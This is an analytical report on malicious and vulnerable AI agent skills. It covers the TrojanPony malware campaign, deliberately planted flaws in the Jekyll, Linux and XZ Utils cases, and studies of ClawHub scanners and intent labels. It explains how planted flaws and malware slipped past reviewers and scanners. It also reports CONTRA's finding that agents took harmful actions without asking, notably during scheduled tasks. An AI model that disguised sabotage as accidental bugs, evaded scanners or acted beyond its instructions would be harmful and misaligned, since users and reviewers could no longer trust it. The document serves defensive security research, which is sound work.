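On November 26, 2026, AIR, the company that had earlier run its own test on unsuspecting users, reported a campaign it named TrojanPony. The campaign combined fake publishers with software from a real one. Since July, the attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of popular coding skills on GitHub. Faisal (2026), in *TrojanPony Hid Windows Malware in Fake AI Coding Skills*, reports that the copies did their advertised jobs but also carried a genuine, digitally signed updater from the text editor Notepad++, which the attacker used to load a program that steals credentials.

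In November, the attacker used a stolen GitHub token to put the same malware into 20 legitimate repositories. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) says that all 20 belonged to one developer and that the best known, learning-cmake, had about 3,300 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. It teaches people to use a software-building tool and is not an LLM app. The published accounts do not explain how the attacker got the token. The malware steals such tokens, so the developer may have installed one of the fake skills. If so, a malicious app helped the attacker compromise honest ones.

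Both groups contained the same malware, so a scanner that recognised it could not have told the impostor from the victim. The attacker also set up an automated job in the 20 repositories to send the projects' secret keys to a chat on the messaging service Telegram. Developers already have access to their own keys, so this job suggests that the projects were victims. An established project with thousands of stars also differs from a new account full of copied skills, but stars are weak evidence. Five of the attacker's repositories had 2,482 stars between them, and AIR suspects that the attacker bought many of these.

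AIR counted 487 public repositories that still contained the malware on November 26. These included the 20 hijacked repositories and 413 forks, which are copies of a repository under someone else's account. Most of the remaining 54 were probably a fake video game and copies of it made by bots. GitHub no longer hosts the original attacker's account, but the forks are still available.

Some of those 413 forks may belong to bots that the attacker controls, and others to programmers who copied a useful skill without knowing what was in it. GitHub could reasonably block all the infected copies at once, because each can harm anyone who installs it, but suspending all the owners would be much less fair. The right response for the hijacked developer is the same as for Cline: removing the malware, replacing the token and checking for automated jobs that the developer did not create.

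On the day of AIR's report, the public registry skills.sh still listed one of the fake skills with passing results from three security scanners. Faisal explains that these scanners check a skill's written instructions and ignore the programs packaged with it. Conversely, the ClawHavoc skills had got past antivirus software because their packages contained harmful instructions but almost no code. AIR advises anyone who ran an infected skill to reinstall the computer's operating system and replace its credentials from a clean device. The number of infected computers is unknown.

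## Deliberate flaws used as cover

A deliberate flaw, such as the missing confirmation step in the hypothetical email assistant, gives a publisher a secret way in and an excuse if someone finds it. The 2024 app store study mentioned that malicious apps might use flaws as a disguise, but did not confirm any examples.

It can be difficult to plant a flaw that is both hard for strangers to find and easy to explain as an accident. A common mistake is a more believable accident than an obscure flaw, but somebody else is also more likely to find it and may exploit it first.

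Two studies of older software tested whether planted flaws could get past reviewers. Kangjie Lu, a computer scientist, helped write both.

### Planted flaws in an approved iPhone app

For *Jekyll on iOS* (2013), Wang, Lu and colleagues planted flaws in an open-source news reader and submitted it to Apple's App Store. Apple approved it after seven days. The researchers installed it on their own test devices, withdrew it from the store, then used the flaws to make it post tweets and record video without the user's consent. Apple's download figures showed that nobody else had installed it.

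Wang and colleagues give a simpler example, a greeting-card app. The app legitimately needs to read the user's address book and contact its publisher's server, but nothing in the code as written sends the address book to that server. The address book is sent only when the publisher exploits the app's deliberate flaw. A reviewer who checked every path through the code would find no theft, and Wang and colleagues say such an app contains no "functional malice" when Apple reviews it.

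A reviewer might still find the flaw, but would have to decide whether the publisher had put it there on purpose. Wang told Arnott, in *Researchers sneak 'Jekyll app' malware into App Store, exploit their own code*, that Apple would need to detect or prevent "intended bugs" in other companies' apps. The study showed that one app with planted flaws could pass review. It did not test whether anyone could detect or prevent such flaws, or how an expert who found them would have judged them.

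To save work, the researchers left code in the news reader that served only the attack and that the app never used in normal operation. Such code can be a clue to sabotage, but legitimate software often contains unused code too. Wang and colleagues also say they could have built the attack entirely from code the app needed, so a careful saboteur could avoid leaving this clue.

### Hostile patches and honest ones in Linux

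The second study concerned the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Anyone can email a proposed change, called a patch, and the kernel's maintainers decide whether to accept it. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent maintainers several small patches under false names. The patches appeared to fix minor bugs but were meant to create more serious flaws. Wu and Lu called such changes "hypocrite commits" in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*. They later withdrew the paper after an outcry over experimenting on maintainers without their consent.

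The researchers sent five patches from the false accounts, according to an LWN report quoted by destinyland in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. One was an ordinary bug fix sent from the wrong account. They meant another to contain a flaw, but they made an error and the patch was valid. The other three had real flaws, and maintainers accepted none of them, though not always because they had noticed the flaw.

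The experiment therefore did not show that the flaws would have reached users. It is better evidence of how people judge intent. According to a reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reviewer spent time trying to mentor the person behind the patches, as one might help an honest beginner.

Eight months later, a senior maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, made the opposite mistake when he took a faulty patch for another experiment. Aditya Pakki, another Minnesota developer, had sent in the patch on April 6, 2021. *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021) reports that Kroah-Hartman knew about the earlier study and told Pakki to stop submitting "known-invalid patches". Pakki said that the patches came from a new automated tool that was not very good. Kroah-Hartman did not believe him, prepared to reverse 190 earlier changes from the university,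 and told other maintainers to reject its future patches by default.

Pakki seems to have been telling the truth. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board soon said that the recent patches appeared to be in good faith. The University of Minnesota agreed in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), but conceded that the patches were superfluous and of poor quality. Machek (2021), a kernel developer replying to the board's report, noted that there had been no deception that year and asked whether the maintainers owed the university an apology too.

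These are only a few patches and reviewers, but they include mistakes in both directions. Replying to dsommers (2021) in *An update on the UMN affair*, a kernel developer posting as "viro" asked for evidence that a malicious plan gives a patch any recognisable features, and the Minnesota affair didn't provide any.

### When the code is no evidence of intent

Wu and Lu collected 138 recorded vulnerabilities that earlier small patches had introduced into the kernel, apparently by accident. The deliberate patches imitated mistakes of this kind, which helps explain why the judgements went wrong. If honest and hostile authors are equally likely to write a given flaw, the code is no evidence of intent. Kroah-Hartman's verdict on Pakki's patch then depended almost entirely on what he already believed about the university.

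The ratio of 1 applies to what a flaw looks like. The presence of a flaw can be weak evidence, because someone who is trying to create flaws will presumably produce more of them. The advisory board's review gives a rough idea of how often honest authors do so. Neowin's *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"* reports that developers re-examined 435 of the university's accepted changes. They found 39 that still needed fixing and 25 that later changes had already fixed:

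(39 + 25) / 435 ≈ 15%

According to the university, the contributors submitted all of these in good faith. Not every error was a security flaw, so 15% is probably too high a rate for vulnerabilities. But suppose 15% of honest patches and every hostile patch contain a flaw. The likelihood ratio would be 1/0.15, or about 6.7. If 1 patch in 1,000 is hostile, finding a flaw would raise the probability of malice from 0.1% to about 0.7%. A real saboteur would also send good patches to win trust, which would lower the ratio.

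Honest mistakes that survive review tend to be well hidden, because reviewers catch the obvious ones. A well-hidden flaw is therefore not necessarily more suspicious than an obvious one. Wu and Lu estimated that maintainers caught 56.6% of one common type of memory error in a baseline group, but only 19.4% when the error depended on parts of the program running at the same time.

### Evidence that can shift the odds

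An investigator can learn more from how people found, used and repaired the flaw, including who exploited it first and whether anyone outside the publisher knew about it by then. The news reader in the Jekyll study accepted data only from the researchers' server, so an attack through its planted flaws would have pointed to the publisher or to someone who had taken over that server. With EchoLeak, by contrast, anyone who could send an email could have been the attacker. An early attack does not prove that the publisher was responsible, because an outsider may find a flaw independently and keep quiet about it.

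The publisher's response to a report can also help show whether a flaw was deliberate. Slowness proves little, since Microsoft and Cline were both slow to fix flaws that they had no reason to want. Rejecting somebody else's working patch, or closing one hole and opening another like it, is more suspicious. By contrast, Wu and Lu's *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* (2020) says that they prepared correct patches in advance and pointed out each flaw as soon as a maintainer responded favourably. This is good evidence that they were doing research. A quick repair alone is weaker evidence of honesty, because a publisher who planted the flaw for its deniability would also want to look cooperative.

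Repeated flaws can mislead an investigator. Edge quotes another kernel developer, Leon Romanovsky, who looked at four of Pakki's accepted patches and thought that three had introduced security holes. If each honest patch independently had a 15% chance of being faulty, the probability of at least three faulty patches in four would be:

4 × 0.15³ × 0.85 + 0.15⁴ ≈ 1.2%

The university says the patches were made in good faith. The calculation overstates the evidence of malice because it treats one author's mistakes as independent. Someone who misunderstands a part of the kernel, or relies on a poor tool, is likely to make the same mistake again. Romanovsky may also have judged some of the patches too harshly, since most of the university's suspect changes turned out to be acceptable. Repeated flaws are stronger evidence of malice if they have different causes but all give access to the same person.

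In the Minnesota case, identity was a better guide to intent than the code. The deliberately flawed patches came from false names, while Pakki sent his under his own name from a university address. But one honest fix came from a false account, and many programmers use pseudonyms for ordinary reasons. A false identity is stronger evidence of bad intent if the contributor has invented a history for it or uses several identities that vouch for one another.

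Preparation may be the best evidence, because it can show that a plan existed before the flaw did. The publisher of the Paperclip copies, for example, registered a misleading web address before the first clean listing. With a planted flaw, the equivalent might be a private message describing the flaw, or a tool for exploiting it, from before the release.

As a safeguard, Wu and Lu suggested that contributors promise not to introduce bugs on purpose. This might make it easier to hold someone responsible later, but it would provide no evidence of intent, because a saboteur would make the promise as readily as anyone else.

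### Two years of preparation in XZ Utils

The 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used in many Linux systems, shows how much a project's history can reveal. Someone using the name "Jia Tan" added a backdoor that, on some of these systems, checked for hidden commands at the start of a remote login. TechTarget reports that the developer Andres Freund discovered it before most Linux distributions had adopted the affected versions.

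The backdoor was too elaborate for anyone to pass off as a mistake, so the main question was who had put it there. Jia Tan could have been an honest developer whose computer an intruder controlled. Freund thought this less likely, according to techyes.pages.dev's *Xz utils linux backdoor attempt*. The activity had gone on for several weeks, during which Jia Tan had discussed related "fixes" on mailing lists. An intruder would have had to keep up the impersonation in public without the real developer noticing.

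The longer record suggests that the backdoor was planned. The programmer Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes more than two years of diligent, effective work under Jia Tan's name before the backdoor appeared. In the summer of 2022, accounts called "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" joined Jia Tan in pressing the project's founder, Lasse Collin, to hand it over. Jia Tan eventually became co-maintainer alongside Collin and could then add code without anyone else's approval, as The Intercept (2024) explains. sec.today's *Social engineering for open-source supply chain attack profit* treats all three identities as fictitious. If the same people ran them, they were working to gain control of the project well over a year before they used that control to add the backdoor.

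Most of this history would have looked innocent in 2023. Honest volunteers also start with small patches and take over from overworked founders, and users of free software often complain about slow progress. Two years of good work is much more common among honest contributors than among saboteurs, so it would have lowered the odds that Jia Tan was malicious. The history became evidence of a plan only after Freund found the backdoor. In a talk on detecting hostile contributors, Shree warns that "anomaly is not maliciousness" and recommends using unusual behaviour only to decide where a person should look.

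If Jia Tan had planted something that looked like an ordinary programming error, Collin might have fixed it and thanked whoever reported it, and nobody would have had much reason to study two years of mailing-list messages. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, say that only luck and manual review stopped the known attempts to put backdoors into widely used open-source projects. People may have recorded other attempts as honest bugs.

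XZ Utils also falls between a malicious app and a compromised one. Jia Tan was no longer an outsider by the time of the attack, but there is no sign that Collin meant harm. Returning to an earlier version removed the backdoor, but that version could still include other code Jia Tan had written since 2021.

### Deliberate flaws in LLM apps

*PhantomSkill* (Lin and Yu, 2026) found that the problem extends to agent skills. In laboratory tests, some automated reviewers were less likely to recognise harmful code as malicious when it looked like an ordinary vulnerability.

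None of the incidents involving Copilot, ClawHub, postmark-mcp, Amazon Q and Cline is a confirmed case of a publisher planting a flaw in an LLM app. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a successful planted flaw would probably be recorded as an accidental vulnerability, perhaps with a CVE number.

### Patching the flaw or removing the publisher

Since intent is so hard to prove, a registry could base its response to a flaw on the danger it poses. Lin and Yu propose that security policies treat exploitable vulnerabilities in skills as potential malicious payloads. A serious flaw puts users in similar danger whether or not it is deliberate, and a registry can block the affected version without accusing anyone.

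Apple seems to have responded to the Jekyll study in this way. In their clarifications, Wu and Lu say that Apple soon isolated the restricted system functions the app had misused. This kind of protection works against a dishonest publisher and also limits the damage when an outsider exploits an honest publisher's mistake.

The Linux maintainers' attempt to act on intent took a lot of work. According to a comment under LWN's article, the board's report thanked 85 developers for helping to re-examine the university's work. Rejecting patches from university addresses by default also affected people at Minnesota who had nothing to do with the study. It would not have stopped the original patches, because the researchers had not sent them from those addresses.

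Registries would need to apply Lin and Yu's proposal narrowly. Blocking every skill that *Agent Skills in the Wild* flagged as vulnerable would remove about a quarter of the skills in that study and mostly punish careless publishers. A more reasonable policy would be to block a skill only when someone has shown that an attacker could exploit the flaw to do serious harm.

The main objection is that a hostile publisher can accept the patch, keep its account and try again. If reviewers catch each planted flaw with probability c, the probability that at least one of n flaws gets through is:

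1 − cⁿ

At Wu and Lu's baseline catch rate of 56.6%, a saboteur has a 43% chance of getting a single flaw past reviewers and an 82% chance of getting at least one of three past them. At the 19.4% catch rate for the harder errors, the chances rise to 81% and 99%. These figures assume that reviewers judge each attempt separately and never become suspicious. Wu and Lu regard their catch rates as upper limits, so the real chances could be higher.

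Removing a publisher helps only if it is hard to return under a new account, which it is not on ClawHub. Jia Tan worked on XZ Utils for more than two years before adding the backdoor, and a ban during that time would have wasted much of the work. Investigating intent is therefore more worthwhile when a publisher has hard-won trust or access that a new account would lack.

A registry can block a dangerous version immediately and decide what to do about the publisher later, as evidence accumulates. In the meantime, it can have someone other than the publisher check the patch, and require outside review of future releases from any publisher with several serious flaws. The Linux board similarly asked the University of Minnesota to have an experienced developer check patches before anyone submitted them. Requiring review burdens careless publishers much less than a ban would, and it makes a second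 planted flaw harder to get through. It doesn't prevent a publisher from using the first flaw before anyone else finds it.

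## Sorting whole registries by intent and by risk

The Linux board needed 85 developers to re-examine one university's patches. A registry the size of ClawHub, which had more than 67,000 skills by the end of May 2026, cannot give every publisher that much attention. It has to rely on software to separate careless publishers from hostile ones, and the results have varied widely. In March, Holzbauer and colleagues found that ClawHub's own scanners had flagged 46.8% of its skills. Two other studies from 2026 put the malicious share of the registry at 8.8% and 0.3%.

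ClawHub changed during those months, but most of the spread probably comes from differences between the labels. Some labels cover undeclared behaviour, some cover dangerous access, and some cover evidence of bad intent.

### Declared and actual behaviour in 49,943 skills

The 8.8% comes from *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, a May 2026 paper by three researchers at Palo Alto Networks. For each skill, their method, BIV, lists the capabilities declared in the description and settings, and separately lists those that appear in the code and instructions. Both lists draw on the same set of 29 capabilities, such as deleting files, reading a password or telling the agent to conceal something.

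Any difference between the two lists is a "deviation". Suppose a weather skill declares that it uses the network and reads files, but its code uses the network and reads an access key. The skill has two deviations: an undeclared capability (reading the key) and an unused declaration (reading files).

The researchers filled in the lists with conventional code analysis and a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had to quote the skill as evidence for each capability it reported. They did not run the skills. They found 250,706 deviations in 39,933 skills, or 80% of the registry. Of the deviations, 135,187 were undeclared capabilities, which matter more to users. The other 115,519 were unused declarations, many of which probably came from copied templates.

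### How a deviation gets an intent label

BIV then assigns each deviation a cause from a list of 36, which includes credential theft, leftover template code and documentation errors. Fifteen fixed rules settle the cases that the researchers consider clear. Claude labels the rest, looking at all of a skill's deviations together to notice combinations such as stealing a password and sending it elsewhere. The rules settle 45.9% of the deviations in the current version of the paper, down from about two-thirds in the first version.

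The researchers labelled 163,754 deviations and attributed 81.1% to developer oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent. Documentation error was the largest cause, at 38.2%, while credential theft accounted for 8.2%.

The 81.1% figure slightly overstates the share of deviations shown to be oversights. It includes 8,004 that the classifier labeled ambiguous, and without them the share falls to about 76%. It also includes unused declarations, which are rarely a sign of an attack. Excluding those gives a better estimate of how often an undeclared capability is hostile. If nearly all of the roughly 30,950 adversarial deviations are undeclared capabilities, about 23% of undeclared capabilities are adversarial.

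Another 86,952 deviations, more than a third of the total, have no intent label. Before classifying anything, the researchers grouped similar deviations into 137 clusters, and almost all of the unlabelled ones did not fit any cluster. The adversarial share of all deviations would be 12% if every unlabelled one were innocent and 47% if every one were hostile. Both extremes are unlikely, but some of the unlabelled deviations could be attacks too unusual to resemble anything else in the registry.

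### From 18.9% of deviations to 8.8% of skills

The researchers judged 4,397 skills malicious, or 8.8% of the registry. This is lower than 18.9% because it counts skills instead of deviations. In a registry of ten skills, for example, two might match their descriptions exactly, seven might have three innocent deviations each, and one might have five adversarial deviations. Then 5 of the 26 deviations (19%) would be adversarial, but only one of the ten skills would be malicious.

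BIV also gives roughly 6,500 skills the milder labels "suspicious" or "potentially unwanted", so a skill can apparently have a worrying deviation without counting as malicious.

The paper reports that 2,490 skills across the registry match at least one multi-stage pattern, in which several deviations fit together as steps of an attack. Its first version counted all of them as malicious. The later version is more cautious, and includes 2,294 of them among its 4,397 malicious skills while giving the other 196 a milder verdict. Even under BIV's own rules, then, a sequence that looks like an attack is not enough to establish the publisher's intent.

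### What the validation covered

A panel of three language models checked a sample of 69 skills and, by majority vote, upheld 68.9% of the capabilities that BIV had extracted. Claude Opus 4.6 alone upheld 84.4%, but it was checking its own extractions. People also checked 150 deviations. Both checks tested whether BIV had described the skills correctly, not whether "oversight" or "adversarial" was the right explanation. The researchers acknowledge that the rates are estimates from a classifier and could change if people checked the labels.

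Another test in the paper suggests that the choice of model matters greatly. The researchers gave several models the same extracted evidence and asked which skills were malicious. The test included 44 real malicious skills from Liu and colleagues' collection. In the paper's first version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 38 of them and Claude Opus 4.6, which produced the intent labels, caught 3. Yang and colleagues later reclassified some of that collection as benign, so Opus may have been right about a few. Judging a whole skill is also a different task from explaining one deviation, but an intent classifier built on Sonnet might still have produced quite different percentages.

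### Three scanners that rarely agree

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on the latest versions of 67,453 ClawHub skills. Four of the six researchers work for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners, and the other two work for the OpenClaw Foundation.

| Scanner | What it looks for | Skills flagged | Share of ClawHub's 206 malicious skills flagged |
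|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Known malware and bad web addresses | 5,225 (7.7%) | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | Dangerous patterns in code and text | 4,434 (6.6%) | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | Risky instructions and excessive access | 32,856 (48.7%) | 6.8% |

Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one of the three scanners, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and just 468 were flagged by all three.

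Some of this disagreement arises because SkillSpector flagged six times as many skills as VirusTotal. Even if it had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, the two would have overlapped on only 16% of the skills that either flagged. The actual overlap was 9.4%. SkillSpector flagged 63% of the skills that VirusTotal flagged, compared with 49% of all skills, so a flag from one makes a flag from the other only slightly more likely.

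Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners give different results because they examine different risks, and the last column of the table supports this. VirusTotal detects malware in a skill's files, while SkillSpector mostly warns about what a skill's instructions would let an agent do. A skill can contain malware even when its instructions are ordinary.

ClawHub's final verdicts come from a language model, in nearly all cases OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It reads the scanners' results and information about where each skill came from and how ClawHub has moderated it. It classified 61.9% of the skills as clean, 37.8% as suspicious and 0.3% as malicious. Of the 206 skills it classified as malicious, 50 had not been flagged by any scanner. The verdicts can't be used to determine which scanner is most accurate, because the model used the scanners' results to reach them. VirusTotal's 72.8% may partly reflect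 how heavily the model weights VirusTotal's results.

"Suspicious" here means that someone should review the skill before trusting it. For example, the suspicious skill "roku" controls a television device and comes from a known OpenClaw maintainer, but its description does not make clear that it also accepts commands through the messaging service Telegram. Koc and colleagues attribute this to poor disclosure, not malice. Like ClawHub's earlier "suspicious" warnings, the label does not distinguish a flaw from an attack.

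SkillSpector's warning about data leaving the computer applied to 3.9% of suspicious skills and 2.9% of clean ones, so it is a weak sign of suspicion. Koc and colleagues also report that more clean skills (1,196) than suspicious ones (996) received the warning, but there were many more clean skills overall.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills, which makes it possible to work out how much an alarm should change a reviewer's mind. A scanner from Cisco flagged 73 of the malicious skills and 33 of the benign ones:

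likelihood ratio = (73/80) / (33/60) ≈ 1.7

If 2% of a registry's skills are malicious, a skill that this scanner flags has about a 3% chance of being malicious. Flags were less informative with the optional language model turned on. The scanner then caught 85% of the malicious skills but also flagged 40 of the 60 benign ones, which made it about 1.3 times as likely to flag a malicious skill as a benign one.

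### Intent and exposure as separate axes

In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) assessed each of 6,309 skills separately for threat and exposure. Threat is their term for evidence of malicious intent. Exposure is the harm that a skill's access would allow, whatever its publisher intended, and is close to what earlier sections called capacity for harm.

The skills came from 2,392 publishers on ClawHub and another marketplace, skillsmp. Pandey and colleagues chose skills of middling popularity and scanned them in July and August 2026. A language model read each skill's complete files. An agent then ran all but three in a sandbox, and a second model assessed the recorded activity for most of them. Liu and colleagues had run only skills that static analysis had already flagged, so they could not show how much access ordinary skills have.

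Each skill received a threat score from 0 to 1. Skills that scored at least 0.5 counted as suspicious, and those that scored at least 0.7 counted as malicious. A separate exposure score, from 0 to 10, combined the reach of the skill's capabilities with features that extend that reach, such as acting without supervision or keeping a memory between sessions.

| Exposure | Benign verdict | Suspicious verdict | Malicious verdict | All skills |
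|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,658 | 0 | 0 | 3,658 |
| Medium | 1,007 | 23 | 0 | 1,030 |
| High | 745 | 75 | 52 | 872 |
| Critical | 561 | 34 | 154 | 749 |
| All levels | 5,971 | 132 | 206 | 6,309 |

Of the 1,621 skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 (81%) were judged benign. A registry that screened only for malicious publishers would miss all of these, although a mistake in one could do as much damage as an attack.

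### An example from each quadrant

Pandey and colleagues do not name any skills, but examples from other studies help to show what each combination looks like.

A writing style guide has low exposure and poses no threat. About half of the sample (3,128 skills) scored zero for exposure, and these were mostly guidance and reference text.

Koc and colleagues describe a skill called "granola" that seems to combine high exposure with honest intent. It uses a login already stored on the computer to copy a user's meeting notes to local files, and its description discloses this. ClawHub judged it clean, but SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100. The user has to decide whether the convenience is worth giving the skill that access.

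High exposure and a threat verdict occurred together in 315 skills. The most common type was offensive security tooling, which made up about a third of all skills with any sign of a threat. Koc and colleagues describe a similar case, "browse", which openly helps agents get past tests meant to block automated visitors. ClawHub called it malicious, although it may not harm the person who installs it. A registry can reasonably refuse to distribute such a tool, but the tool is quite different from one that steals from its users.

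No skill with low exposure received a threat verdict, and only 23 with medium exposure did. A low-exposure threat is possible in principle. The skill that falsified malaria figures, for example, could mislead people without accessing any private data.

The empty cells may partly result from the method. Pandey and colleagues counted each finding on only one axis, but the same model usually produced the findings on both axes from the same files. A model that labels a skill hostile may also describe the skill's access in more alarming terms.

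### How far the two axes are independent

An email assistant's permissions tell us almost nothing about its publisher's intent, but exposure is somewhat informative across this whole sample. High or critical exposure occurred in 93% of the flagged skills and 22% of the benign ones, a likelihood ratio of about 4.3. The ratio is this high because the benign group includes thousands of style guides and similar documents. It would probably have been much closer to 1 if Pandey and colleagues had compared email skills only with other email skills.

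They checked whether benign verdicts concealed malicious skills by reading 140 randomly chosen benign skills in full. They found no missed threats, so the rate across the benign group is likely at most about 2.1%. But only about 31 of the 140 would have had high or critical exposure, and with a sample that small, up to about 9% of the high-exposure group, or roughly 120 of the 1,306, could still be malicious. The claim that most of this group is benign still holds, but the evidence for it is weaker than the 2.1% figure suggests.

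There is less evidence for the threat verdicts. Human review of 91 flagged skills was unfinished, so nobody knows how many of the 338 suspicious and malicious verdicts are correct. When the researchers scanned 89 skills again, 84% of the verdicts stayed the same. Reading the files produced 303 threat flags and running the skills produced 44, but the two methods overlapped on only 11. Metano Labs, where several of the researchers work, built the scanner, and no outsider has evaluated it.

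Pandey and colleagues note that their 5.4% threat rate is close to the 5.2% in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, and treat this as weak support. The support is very weak, because the earlier figure came from automatic severity ratings that turned out to be poor indicators of intent.

The researchers had not reported the flagged skills to either marketplace because they wanted to finish the human review first. Waiting protects publishers from false accusations, but it leaves any malicious skills available in the meantime.

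Which marketplace looks worse also depends on whether we measure threat or exposure risk. On a slightly broader measure of threat, the threat rate was 6.6% on skillsmp and 3.6% on ClawHub. But 65.6% of ClawHub skills carried some notable exposure risk, compared with 39.0% on skillsmp, perhaps because skillsmp has more plain documents.

A marketplace could use the exposure results without accusing anyone. The sample contained 628 skills with all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": private data, outside content and a way to send data out. Pandey and colleagues suggest reading such skills by hand before publication. They also found that only 770 of 6,061 skills with readable settings used the optional field for listing tools, and 457 of those lists omitted something the skill could do. Such incomplete disclosure makes BIV's 80% deviation rate easier to believe and less alarming.

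Some skills are vulnerable because of something outside their own files, so a reviewer could read every line of such a skill and find it harmless. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned code repositories that a stranger could have taken over, affecting 121 skills in marketplace listings. One of those skills had more than 1,000 installations.

### Harmful actions that nobody intended

Pandey and colleagues measured what a skill could reach when someone installs it normally. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *CONTRA*, looked for circumstances in which an ordinary skill would lead an agent to do something harmful. They took the 473 most downloaded skills on ClawHub and had a language model propose several harmful actions for each, 1,590 in all. For a skill that controls a speaker, one proposed action was raising the volume to an unsafe level.

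An automated search then varied the agent's settings, such as its personality, memory and scheduled tasks. The settings could not ask for the harmful action or contain a hidden instruction. The search tried up to 125 variations and stopped when one worked. All the tools were simulated.

The search succeeded for 39.2% of the actions and for at least one action in 75.1% of the skills. Agents sometimes took vague instructions to an extreme. They were more likely to act without asking during a scheduled task than after a direct instruction from a user. A separate model judged 91.8% of the successful settings to be benign.

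The 75.1% success rate is a worst case that a determined search can find, not the chance that a typical user will be harmed. The rate also depends on the agent, ranging from 32.5% to 75.3% across five models in a smaller test with 25 skills. As with the 616 chatbots, part of the weakness comes from a model that the app's publisher did not train.

Nöther and colleagues call these actions "malicious", but their experiment had no malicious publisher, user or attacker, so "harmful" would be more accurate. "Vulnerable" also fits some of the skills poorly, because the fault may lie in the agent or its settings. "Exposure" is a better description because it doesn't imply that anyone made a mistake.

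### Five labels for 182,699 records

In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used five labels for intent and had to reconcile the labels of thirteen public collections, including those of Koc and colleagues and Liu and colleagues.

| Label | Records | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 8,779 | The source supports intentional malicious or unauthorised behaviour |
| Vulnerable | 1,451 | The source reports a weakness without enough evidence of malice |
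| Harmful or dual-use | 139 | The case could help someone do harm, but is not an intentionally malicious skill |
| Benign | 142,490 | The source presents the skill as safe |
| Uncertain | 29,840 | The source gives a warning too weak to support another label |

These figures don't measure how common malicious skills are, because researchers created many of the malicious examples for testing. Wang and colleagues could confirm that 413 of the 8,414 malicious skills that met the benchmark's stricter requirements came from real registries or repositories. Another 3,944 came from a collection that mixed real and generated examples.

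Wang and colleagues record the strength and type of the evidence separately from intent. A scanner's verdict alone is never enough for the "malicious" label. They labelled even the skills that ClawHub judged malicious as "uncertain", because a language model had made that judgement from scanner results.

The uncertain records seem to come from just two collections. Koc and colleagues had 25,504 suspicious and 206 malicious skills, and Liu and colleagues had 4,130 skills that static analysis flagged but later tests did not confirm:

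25,504 + 206 + 4,130 = 29,840

This is exactly the number of uncertain records. "Uncertain" therefore mostly means that an automated system raised an alarm and nobody settled the matter.

Wang and colleagues accepted weaker evidence for benign labels than for malicious ones. The 41,743 skills that ClawHub judged clean and the 94,093 in which Liu and colleagues' static analysis found nothing appear to account for 95% of the 142,490 benign records. Automated checks missed many malicious skills in other tests, so a clean result is also uncertain. The researchers therefore mark these labels as weak and leave them out of the main benchmark, which contains only 2,235 benign skills. Citing the 142,490 total without mentioning the weak labels would overstate what is known.

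The "vulnerable" label has a similar problem. By subtraction, 1,014 of the 1,451 records were labeled "suspicious" in the collection they came from, so "vulnerable" does not always mean that somebody has demonstrated an exploitable flaw.

Strong labels can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues found 34 skills with essentially the same text labeled malicious in one collection and benign in another, and excluded them. They kept all 157 of Liu and colleagues' skills as strongly supported malicious examples, although Yang and colleagues had confirmed only 95 of them.

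### What an "uncertain" label is good for

An "uncertain" label protects publishers from accusations that the evidence cannot support. It also keeps researchers from using one scanner's uncertain verdicts as the correct answers when they test another. If they used ClawHub's verdicts that way, a new scanner could score well by repeating ClawHub's mistakes.

With an "uncertain" label for ambiguous and unlabelled deviations, BIV would have classed about 50% of all deviations as oversight, 12% as adversarial and 38% as uncertain. Oversight would still be about four times as common as malice, so the main finding would hold, but readers would see how many deviations remained unexplained.

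Labeling a skill uncertain also has drawbacks, because users still have to decide whether to install it and the registry still has to decide whether to offer it. If researchers leave uncertain skills out of their tests, they remove many of the hardest cases, and a scanner may look better than it is. Attackers would benefit if their skills stayed uncertain indefinitely. The label is most useful when it comes with a reason and a next step, such as asking the publisher where a skill sends its data.

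Even without the uncertain cases, scanners did badly in Wang and colleagues' tests. A simple text classifier, trained on some collections and tested on others, caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of the benign ones. Cisco's scanner, with a strict threshold, flagged only 1.1% of the benign skills but caught just 2.5% of the malicious ones. Another scanner, SkillFortify, flagged 49.9% of the benign skills and 25.3% of the malicious ones, so the skills it flagged were less likely to be malicious than those it didn't.

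### Inferring intent from the behaviour it is meant to explain

BIV's intent labels are meant to explain why a skill does something it did not declare, but the classifier infers the cause from the behaviour itself. The first rule in the paper's list labels any undeclared attempt to control the agent's instructions as hijacking. Another labels credential access combined with a network connection as credential theft.

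The researchers then report that 96% of the undeclared instruction-level capabilities were adversarial, as were 56% of the deviations involving credentials. They interpret the 96% as a sign that nearly every such capability is suspect. But the rules largely determined this result in advance. If the same behaviour had been classed as carelessness, the same skills would have produced the opposite result.

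The difficulty can be stated exactly. If B is the behaviour that a classifier observes and L is an intent label that it computes from B alone, then:

P(malicious | B, L) = P(malicious | B)

A reviewer who already knows the behaviour learns nothing more about intent from the label, so treating both as evidence counts the same thing twice. The label can still be a useful summary, and a language model may notice a combination that a person would overlook.

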